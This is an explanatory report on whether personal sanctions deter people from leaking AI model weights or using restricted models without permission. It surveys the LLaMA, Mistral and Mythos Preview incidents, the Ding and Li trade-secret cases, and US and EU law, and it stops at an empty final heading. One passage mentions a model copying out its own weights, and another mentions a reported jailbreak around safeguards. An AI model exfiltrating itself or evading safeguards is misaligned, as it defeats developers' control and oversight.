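# Personal sanctions for unauthorised access to and release of AI models: do they deter?

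## What is a personal sanction, and what counts as unauthorised access or release?

A personal sanction is a penalty on a named individual, such as dismissal, loss of access, a bar from a line of work, a fine, prison or blocked assets. Employers, courts and regulators have long imposed such penalties in other fields. A newer question is whether they would deter people from using frontier AI models (models at or near the highest general capability of their time) without permission, or from giving such models away. Nobody appears to have measured the effect directly, so any answer has to rely on a few AI cases, analogies with other fields and general research into deterrence.

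Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding holes in software, and lets only approved companies use it. One of those companies gives a login to a contractor, who lets three friends use the model out of curiosity. None of them attacks anybody. Who should be penalised? Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a third-party contractor was also involved in the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

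The contractor is the obvious person to sanction, since she knew the rule and broke it. But her employer picked her and gave her the login, and the developer decided that a login was enough protection. A fine on either company would be a sanction on an organisation, and it might cost no individual very much. Personal sanctions could also fall on people within those companies, such as an administrator who never checked the account or an executive who approved the arrangement. Which person to punish depends on what each one did and what they obtained.

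### Weights, hosted access and vetted access

The friends used the model but never possessed it. Possessing a model means having a copy of its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Users send requests through a web page or an API (application programming interface) and receive only the answers. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, and close one user's account or everyone's. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same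 day that the company was removing both models for all users, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Authorised users therefore lost their authorisation without having done anything.

A developer cannot switch off a copy of the weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, explains that a developer that has published weights cannot rescind access to them or moderate what people do with them. A download site can delete its copy, but anyone who already has the file can pass it on by other means. The French company Mistral AI chose to publish one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone may download, come with "no undo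 button". Safeguards don't reliably survive either, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them by fine-tuning, a further round of training on new data that costs much less than the original training.

Very large models mostly run in commercial data centres, and NTIA counts this as a factor in how well takedown requests work, since a legal demand can reach a cloud company more easily than a laptop. A takedown still leaves the copy on somebody's disk. An irreversible leak is also not always serious. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, exempts a model from its security commitment if at least one more capable model is already available for download.

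Still, the difference matters a great deal for punishment. A developer can stop someone from misusing hosted access and then consider what to do about the person, but it can't recall weights once they get out. A penalty can then only help by deterring people beforehand or by preventing the same person from doing it again.

Vetted access means that only approved people or organisations can use a restricted model. The model is usually hosted, though a developer can also give the weights to vetted researchers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups who seek special access: governments, independent evaluators who test models for safety, and security specialists who use the models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing served the security specialists. According to Tech Brew (2026), it gave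 more than 40 technology firms and other institutions exclusive use of Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work.

OpenAI describes its scheme for cybersecurity work as "identity and trust-based", and its model refuses fewer requests from defenders it has vetted. In its Daybreak programme, OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the intended use and the risks, and grants approval in two tiers. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is open only to approved organisations, with some individual exceptions, and gives access to specialised cyber models that other users cannot reach. The most recent of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval, and programs can call it only from network addresses on an approved list.

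Once OpenAI has approved an organisation, that organisation's administrators choose which employees get access. Daybreak's terms forbid sharing the access or selling it to third parties. But it is the employer who knows which employee was using the access, particularly when several colleagues use the same project key. A developer that wants to act against an individual may therefore need the employer's help to identify them.

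The terms also differ between developers. RUSI complains that AI companies set their access rules ad hoc, with no shared standard for who qualifies and no clear recourse for those they turn down. What counts as "unauthorised" therefore usually depends on the particular developer's terms.

### Four acts

People tend to use the word "leak" for quite different things. *Recital 115* of the EU's AI Act separately lists accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, unauthorised access and model theft. To work out who might face a penalty, it is more useful to sort the deliberate acts by who commits them.

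An insider, someone with a legitimate reason to be near the material, may take weights or secrets. "Secrets" here includes things like chip designs and training software, which are not a working model but can save a competitor years of effort. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of weights and says that financial pressure, foreign recruitment or ideology might turn an employee. The first person to sanction is the employee or contractor. Whoever recruited or paid them could also be sanctioned, as could the head of a company that knowingly received the material.

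Model weights can also get out without an insider, if a model copies them out itself. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU code already mentioned (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among the serious security breaches that it asks signatories to report within five days of learning that their model was involved. When a model copies out its own weights, no person has stolen them, so the only people who might be held responsible are those who ran the system or were supposed to secure it.

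A university laboratory or outside evaluator might receive weights lawfully, under terms that forbid further copying, and someone there might copy them anyway. A personal sanction could apply to that person, to the person who signed the terms, and to strangers who repost the file. The strangers never signed anything, so a case against them would need a ground other than breach of contract. Enforcement is hard even against people who did accept terms. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Leaks can also be hard to trace. If a dozen laboratories hold identical copies, the leaked file does not show which laboratory it came from, unless the developer marked each copy beforehand.

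An outsider may use a hosted model without permission, by borrowing or buying a login, guessing the model's network location or lying on an application form. The outsider does not obtain the weights. The contractor's friends fall into this category, and the contractor herself gave them access. All four could be named, as could a person who sells accounts for a living, which seems a good deal worse than showing a model to friends.

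Unauthorised access does not include jailbreaking, where a user prompts a model to bypass its safeguards. A paying customer who jailbreaks a model may be breaking the terms of service, but the developer has allowed them to use it. The AI Act's recital likewise lists circumventing safety measures separately from unauthorised access.

Finally, a developer or researcher may publish a model that a rule forbids them to publish. Unlike in the cases above, the publisher made the weights or holds them legitimately, so they have wronged no owner and have only broken the public rule. A sanction could name the researcher who uploaded the file, but the executive who approved the release is a more natural target. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* would make that executive easier to find, because signatories decide in advance which managers, such as the head of research or head of product, are responsible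 for the most serious risks. A different executive, who does not run the business that creates those risks, monitors them, and a board committee or similar body oversees both. The Code attaches no personal penalty to any of these posts.

Publishing a model is forbidden only if a rule prohibits it, and few such rules have existed. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. A year later Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a developer may release weights, so one company could freely publish what another considered too dangerous.

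Accidental leaks are outside this scope. An engineer who leaves a storage folder open to the internet has not decided to release anything, so never weighed a leak against its consequences. A penalty might make the next engineer more careful, but that is a question about negligence.

### The ladder of sanctions

The table runs roughly from the mildest sanction to the harshest.

| Sanction | Who can impose it | What it does to the person |
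|---|---|---|
| Loss of account | The developer, or the administrator at the user's employer | Ends use of the model, as long as the person cannot get back in under another name |
| Dismissal | The employer; a developer can press a supplier to remove a contractor | Ends the job and the access that came with it |
| Civil suit | The developer or another injured party, through a court | Damages, or an order to stop using or sharing the material |
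| Bar from a field | A regulator, a court or a professional body with power over that field | Keeps the person out of an activity for a time or for life |
| Prosecution | Public prosecutors; a court decides guilt and sentence | A fine, prison and a criminal record |
| Blocked assets | A government, usually without a trial | Freezes property and cuts off banking within that government's reach |

The order is only rough. An asset freeze has little effect on someone who owns nothing in the country that imposes it, while dismissal from a well-paid research job could hurt more than most fines.

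Private companies control the first two sanctions and can impose them within hours, on whatever evidence they consider sufficient. The rest require somebody to persuade a court or an agency. Bars are the least familiar sanction in AI. The US Food and Drug Administration can ban a person from providing services to drug companies, which it calls debarment, but AI research has no general licence that an authority could take away. The nearest private equivalent would be for developers to refuse the same person a job or vetted access, either independently or by agreement.

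Prosecution and asset freezes have both already come up in connection with AI secrets. *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, covers the one-year jail sentence a former Google engineer received in September 2026. It also covers measures the State Department took the following month under a trade-secrets law enacted in early 2023, which may include freezing assets. The report names firms as the targets of those measures, so they are an example of asset freezing but not yet of a personal sanction.

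Not every sanction fits every act. A developer cannot dismiss an outsider it never employed. A company that illegally publishes its own model will not sue over the release and may well be pleased with the executive who approved it, so any sanction has to come from the state. An insider can face nearly every sanction in the table.

### What a sanction is supposed to do

Deterrence is prevention through fear of the penalty. A penalty may deter the person who has already suffered it, or others who hear about it. If the contractor's colleagues avoid sharing their logins because she lost her job, her dismissal deterred them.

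Incapacitation prevents offences by removing the person's means or position to offend. Closing the contractor's account does this even if she is not afraid and nobody else learns of it. A bar can both incapacitate and deter, so a fall in offences after one would not by itself show which effect caused it.

Certainty is the probability that an offender will be caught and punished, and severity is the size of the punishment. A ten-year sentence imposed on one leaker in a hundred is severe but uncertain, whereas an account closure that follows almost every offence is mild but certain. A legislature can raise severity by rewriting a statute, but certainty depends on things like access logs and whether anyone can tell whose copy of the weights leaked.

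## Who has been punished so far for AI leaks and unauthorised access?

Nobody appears to have faced a public penalty for leaking an AI model's weights. No one is known to have been sanctioned for the leaks from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024 or, so far, for using Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026. Two engineers, Linwei Ding of Google and Xuechen Li of xAI, have been taken to court, but over trade secrets. Only Ding has been sentenced to prison, and the documents he took described chips and data centres and included no model weights.

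### LLaMA and Mistral

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one, but nobody has publicly identified the person. Meta had given the same files to many people, and it has never said that it could trace the leaked copy to any of them.

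Meta responded to the leak by sending takedown requests to sites that hosted the LLaMA weights or tools for downloading them. It also acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to demand an explanation. Their complaint was about how the company had released the model. The following month Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, on terms that permitted most commercial use. After that it had little reason to look for whoever had leaked the old model. More than three years after the leak, nobody is known to have been sanctioned for it.

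Mistral had a much better idea of where its leak came from. In late January 2024, an account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, posted a large language model under an unfamiliar name. Users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of its early-access customers had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built on top of Llama 2. Mensch added that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise its file. He didn't explain how the company traced the leak, but giving each customer a copy with a different watermark would be one way to do it.

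So Mistral knew which customer was responsible, and that customer could presumably have worked out which employee, but Mensch named neither. He left a comment on the file's page suggesting that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, and did not publicly demand that the file be taken down. There is no public record of a dismissal, a lawsuit or a charge. The customer may have disciplined the employee privately, but people outside the two companies would not have known about it and so would not have been deterred.

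The Mistral leak is the more informative of the two, because a failure to identify the leaker can't explain the lack of punishment. Mistral seems not to have wanted to punish anyone. It already gave away the weights of other models, and the leaked one was out of date. Neither leak is much evidence of how a developer would treat someone who published the weights of a model it now considers dangerous. In 2023 and 2024, the owners had lost some control over a product, and both were moving towards open release anyway.

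### Claude Mythos Preview

Members of a private channel on the chat service Discord used Mythos Preview without permission, and one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. They used the hosted model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

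The group had access from 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model and its restricted programme for defenders. The public learned of it two weeks later because members of the group told Bloomberg, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. It is unclear from that response whether Anthropic had noticed anything before the journalists called. Two days after the story broke, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, repeated Bloomberg's finding that the group still had access, so its members had not yet faced even the mildest sanction available, the loss of an account.

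No announcement has named the contractor or any other member of the group, and no dismissal, lawsuit or prosecution is publicly known. They may still have been sanctioned privately. Anthropic could have cut off the group and had the contractor removed within a day of Bloomberg's call, and it would have had no obligation to tell anyone.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies could probably use the model. He may well be right about the general risk, but the contractor in this case worked for Anthropic itself, so the company would have faced this problem even with a much shorter list of partners. A shorter list might still have made an unauthorised user easier to spot.

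### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about them. The four trade secrets in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) were:

- specifications for one generation of Google's own AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit);
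- specifications for a later generation of the same chip;
- specifications for Google's systems built around GPUs (graphics processing units), which it buys from another company;
- the design of the software that shares out work among all these chips.

By the time of the trial, the charges also covered SmartNIC, a Google networking component, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* puts the quantity taken at more than 1,000 files in the expanded indictment of February 2025, twice the figure in the original charges, and at over 2,000 pages in the evidence at trial.

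According to prosecutors, Ding began uploading files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. In about June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, offered to make him its chief technology officer, at roughly $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent almost five months in China that winter and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

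Google logged employees' file transfers and used both software and analysts to look for suspicious activity, but it took 19 months from Ding's first upload to find out what he had done. It first noticed a later batch of files, which he uploaded on 2 December 2023, and an investigator questioned him within a week. Ding said that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies. Six days after signing, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Prosecutors said that he also downloaded the stolen material to his own computer later in December.

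On about 29 December, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. This led Google to lock his laptop and search his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when he was in China. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, a day before his flight. Had Google heard about the conference two weeks later, Ding would probably have been in China, and any American penalty would have been much harder to impose.

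Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over the trial, described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling covered by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, so the thief's skill probably doesn't explain the delay. A better organised insider who kept away from investor conferences might not have appeared in any list of cases.

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, less than ten weeks after Google had identified him. The trial did not begin until January 2026. It lasted 11 days, and the jury took three hours to convict him on every count, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven of the 14 counts were for stealing trade secrets and seven were for economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so.

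After the verdict, Craig Missakian, the US attorney whose office prosecuted Ding, said that the jury had sent "a clear message" that such theft would not go unpunished. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. On 20 August 2026, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would be helping the Chinese government. The judge considered the period from May 2022 to April 2023, and Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, which prosecutors had emphasised, came later in 2023. The seven trade-secret convictions stood.

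Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, during which a court can set conditions and send him back to prison for breaking them. He also ordered Ding to pay the victim about $189,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. NDTV Profit, citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, gives $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500. With either figure, the restitution and fine together come to a little over a year of the salary that Rongshu had offered him, excluding any shares.

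Ding's sentence was short compared with the ten-year maximum on each trade-secret count, and a small fraction of what headlines had led readers to expect in January. But it was roughly twice the top of the standard sentencing range, which was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit. Chhabria said that range did not fully reflect how serious the offence was.

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and argued that the publicity and the damage to his life were already enough to deter others. "Mr. Ding will never again hold a position of trust at a technology company," they wrote in a memorandum quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. They added that his company was defunct and that he might have to leave the United States. Chhabria said at the hearing that, whether he considered the seriousness of the offence, deterring others or deterring Ding himself,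 "the idea of a noncustodial sentence is hard to swallow for me".

Neither side could point to a measured effect on other engineers, so both relied on intuition. The defence's point was reasonable, since a well-paid engineer may well dread losing a career more than spending some months in prison. But the argument is strongest for people who want to stay in the American industry, and Ding had already arranged to leave it. Deporting him would be a strange penalty, since it would probably send him to the place where prosecutors said he meant to use the documents. The sentence, as reported, did not bar him from working in AI.

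The punishment isn't final either. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

On 19 October 2026, the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese companies: Zhisuan, the start-up funding programme MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department said that MiraclePlus had provided seed money in return for a stake in Zhisuan, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denied having invested and said that it had received no warning, The Straits Times reported. Prosecutors had alleged in 2024 that Ding signed over seven per cent of Zhisuan to a company affiliated with MiraclePlus.

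If Zhisuan was defunct by then, sanctions could do little more to it, so the measure mostly hurt the alleged backer. The department could also have named Ding. When it first used the same law, in February 2026, it designated a Russian national, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies in a non-AI case about secrets stolen from an American firm, according to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets Stolen* (2026).

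### Xuechen Li

A civil court can act much faster than a criminal one. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, xAI alleged that Li had admitted stealing trade secrets about Grok, its AI model, to take to OpenAI. xAI said the copying happened in July, so by its own account it identified Li, confronted him and went to court within weeks.

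In early September Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that holds things in place until a court can hear both sides. It kept Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor of xAI while xAI tried to make sure that he no longer had its material. Of all the sanctions in these cases, this comes closest to a bar from the field, but it was temporary, and Lin imposed it before anyone had proved that Li had done anything wrong. It was meant to stop him from using or passing on the secrets, so it was incapacitation more than punishment. An order like this could still frighten other engineers, because the field moves so fast that a few months away can set a researcher back a good deal.

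xAI then sued OpenAI separately, and that case went badly. Lin rejected xAI's claims, and when the company came back in March 2026 with an amended complaint she dismissed that too, on 15 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take the secrets. xAI had pointed to OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects and about where he would fit best. Lin considered these a "routine" part of hiring, and worried that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about earlier work.

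The ruling decided whether OpenAI was liable but did not resolve the accusation against Li. No final judgment or damages against him have been publicly reported, so the claims remain allegations. So far, almost all of the burden has fallen on Li, while OpenAI, the company he was allegedly trying to benefit, has won. Ding's alleged backers have fared much worse, but they faced a government department that could act without first persuading a judge.

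### The cases side by side

These are the best-documented cases and not a complete list, since other AI companies have also sued former employees over trade secrets.

| Case | Act | Known sanction on a person | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Someone published weights that Meta had given to approved researchers | None | None known after more than three years |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee published weights | None, although Mistral knew which customer was responsible | None known after more than two years |
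| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A private group used a restricted hosted model through a contractor | None | None known after six months |
| Linwei Ding, Google | An employee took documents about chips and data centres | Almost a year in prison, two years of supervised release, restitution and a fine; under appeal | Four years and three months from the first upload; two years and eight months after Google found it |
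| Xuechen Li, xAI | An engineer allegedly took secrets about Grok | Temporary limit on AI work for competitors; no final judgment reported | Under two months from the alleged copying |

Five cases are enough to show that American prosecutors can convict an AI engineer at trial, and that a judge can keep another away from competitors within weeks. In both instances the employer knew whom to accuse and wanted to pursue him. Meta never publicly identified its leaker, and Mistral apparently did not want to punish a leaker it could have found.

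The cases can't show how many people the penalties deterred, because there is no record of an engineer who thought about copying files, remembered Ding and decided against it. There is also no record of those who copied files and were never caught, and Ding was nearly one of them. Li's alleged copying came 16 months after Ding's indictment, and the Discord group started using Mythos Preview about ten weeks after Ding's conviction. If xAI's account is true, the publicity around Ding did not stop either Li or the group. But a contractor's friends who were trying out a new model by building websites may not have seen themselves as similar to a man convicted of economic espionage.

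Comparing leaks before and after Ding's sentence wouldn't show whether sanctions deter people either. His sentence is only weeks old, developers have been changing their security at the same time, and the models have become far more valuable to steal. Nobody has yet stood trial for leaking weights, so a researcher considering it has no precedent for estimating the penalty.

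## What can the law do to a named person today, and what is proposed?

Prosecutors in the United States can already charge someone who leaks a model's weights. Trade-secret law, under which they convicted Linwei Ding, would probably cover the leak, and export-control law, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, might too. Using a hosted model without permission can also be a crime, though often a minor one. Laws written for AI do much less to individuals, because they mostly put duties on developers and fine the ones that neglect them. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none is known to have become law by December 2026.

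### Stealing secrets

In the US, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison per count and a fine, normally capped at $250,000 for an individual. Prosecutors must prove that the information was valuable because competitors did not have it, and that its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. They must also prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it, intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. The maximum rises to 15 years and $5 million for economic espionage, which also requires a link to a foreign government. Prosecutors failed to prove that link against Ding.

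The weights of a closed frontier model would probably qualify as a trade secret, since a competitor would pay a great deal for them and the developer guards them closely, but no court has had to decide whether they do. The case would have been harder to make for LLaMA's weights because Meta had already sent them to many researchers for free. A defence lawyer would have asked how secret they still were and what Meta had lost.

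Motive could be a problem for prosecutors too. Suppose an engineer posts the weights online because he thinks everyone should have them. He makes no money, but the law only requires that he intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and many companies would welcome a free frontier model. A jury might still find that intention harder to believe than it would in Ding's case, because Ding had a start-up in Shanghai. Strangers who download the weights from a public link a month later are even harder to convict, because the weights may no longer be secret by then.

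The owner can also sue in federal court. The court can award damages, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious, and order the defendant not to use the material. It cannot stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know, and it needs evidence that they might misuse the secrets before it puts conditions on their employment. A judge could therefore extend an order like the one against Xuechen Li if xAI showed that he might still use or pass on its files, but not simply because he remembers how xAI built Grok.

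The State Department used a trade-secrets law against Ding's company and the Russian national Sergey Zelenyuk. The law covers serious thefts from Americans and lets the government block foreigners' property and refuse them visas.

### Using a model without permission

The main American law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A person who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it faces up to one year in prison for a first offence. The maximum rises to five years if they did it for commercial advantage or private gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

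The Discord group that used Claude Mythos Preview to build simple websites would probably fall at the bottom of this range, assuming that a model's answers count as information. Using unauthorised access to commit fraud is a separate five-year offence, but it has an exception that fits hosted AI models rather well. The offence does not apply if the defendant got only the use of the computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year. A few friends trying out a model might stay under the limit, but somebody who resold access to hundreds of customers would not.

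The contractor who let the group in is harder to prosecute, because she had permission to use the model herself. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access when he looked up a licence plate for money, because he was allowed to search the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, an engineer who copies files he is entitled to open does not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so prosecutors would have to rely on trade-secret law. They could still charge the contractor with helping her friends to get in. Passing on a password is also an offence if she intended to defraud someone, with a maximum sentence of one year for a first conviction.

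Other countries define the offence differently. Britain's Computer Misuse Act allows up to two years in prison for knowingly unauthorised access, even if the intruder obtains nothing.

### Sending a model abroad

Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technology out of the country. In American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. An engineer in California could therefore commit an export offence by giving a controlled file to a foreign colleague in the same office.

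Penalties for export-control violations are much heavier than those for computer misuse. The US Code's *Penalties* section on export control sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual who wilfully breaks the rules. The same maximum applies to anyone who attempts a violation, conspires to commit one or helps with one. The Commerce Department can also impose civil penalties after a hearing, without proving that the person acted wilfully. The civil fine for each violation can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the department raises the dollar figure with inflation.

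The Commerce Department can also bar a person from exporting controlled items. After certain criminal convictions, it can deny them the right to export anything, controlled or not, for up to ten years. It may extend that bar to people connected with the offender through ownership or a position of responsibility. Anyone who defies a denial order commits a new violation.

This ten-year bar is the closest thing in current American law to a sanction that could follow an AI researcher from one employer to the next. It would inconvenience a researcher at a company with offices in several countries, where sending code to London might be an export, but it would not stop anybody from training models in California. The convictions that trigger it include espionage, smuggling and lying to federal officials but, oddly, not theft of trade secrets, so Ding's surviving convictions would not trigger it.

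None of this applies unless the item is under export control. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration controlled the export of weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but not of weights that anyone could already download. On paper, that made it an offence to send a closed frontier model to many foreign countries without a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule. The rule can therefore deter only people who expect that policy to change.

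### The June 2026 letter

Commerce took a much broader view of its powers in the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular exporter needs a licence for a particular item. Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere. Commerce also treated remote access through an API as a "release" of the model, although such access transfers no weights.

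The concern behind the export controls was a jailbreak, not a leak. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the government about a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw too narrow to justify recalling a product.

An individual's legal exposure depends heavily on whether remote access counts as a release. Lending a login to a foreign friend would ordinarily be computer misuse, with a maximum sentence of perhaps a year. If the friend's access is an unlicensed export, the maximum is 20 years. A contractor who had never heard of the letter could hardly have broken it wilfully. But an Anthropic manager who had read it and let a foreign colleague keep using Mythos 5 would have faced a serious legal risk, because the statute also covers anyone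 who causes, permits or approves a violation.

Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, raised several objections to the letter:

- Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology normally comes under control because someone needs it to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify any such item.
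- In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had taken the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website.
- A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access. Its sponsors would have little reason to propose that if the department already had the power.
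- The letter relied partly on rules about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it required a licence for foreigners everywhere.

The firm accepted that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. Commerce had also cited a separate power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That power suits a worldwide limit better than the military-intelligence rules do, but the objection about remote access still applies.

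The old advisory opinions would be especially useful to an individual defendant. A criminal conviction requires wilfulness, and someone who had read Commerce's statements that remote access is not an export could argue that they did not knowingly break the law. They could still face civil penalties.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the limits on Mythos 5. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. No individual is publicly known to have faced a penalty over the letter. Because the restrictions lasted only 18 days, the courts may never decide whether Commerce was right, and it could do the same again.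 Commerce has continued to act on remote use. In November it issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Laws written for AI

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "providers", which can be individuals, companies or public bodies. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Providers who neglect their duties for general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or three per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, the maximum fine is at least €35 million. The Act itself does not provide for prison sentences.

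A researcher acting alone who publishes a model might be fined under the EU AI Act. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that publication can turn a researcher into a provider. The Act exempts models developed and put into service purely for scientific research. Wernick and Meding read this exemption as covering work inside a laboratory or with a direct collaborator, but not uploading the model to a site such as Hugging Face. A separate exemption for research and development ends when the model reaches the market.

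Wernick and Meding's reading is plausible but not settled. Under the Act, a model is put on the market only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and they acknowledge that this phrase is unclear. A doctoral student who shares a model alongside a paper has a good argument that the sharing wasn't commercial. Open-source models have some exemptions, and under one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, people who develop general-purpose models for scientific research should not have to comply. Wernick and Meding also say that the fines are aimed mainly at companies, though universities can face them too. Fines must be proportionate, so a student would not realistically be fined €15 million.

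The Act is poorly suited to punishing someone who steals and leaks another company's model, because that person did not develop the model and would not normally become its provider by posting the file. Developers of the most capable models must protect them against theft, so a company whose weights were stolen could be fined under the Act even though the thief could not. Any penalty for the thief would have to come from national criminal law.

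Neither of the two best-known American state laws on AI sets a fine or prison term for an employee who leaks a model or an executive who approves its release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lone researcher would fall far below both laws' revenue thresholds.

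SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of model weights only if it causes death or injury. A developer that knew of no such harm would not have to tell the state about the theft.

### Proposals in Congress

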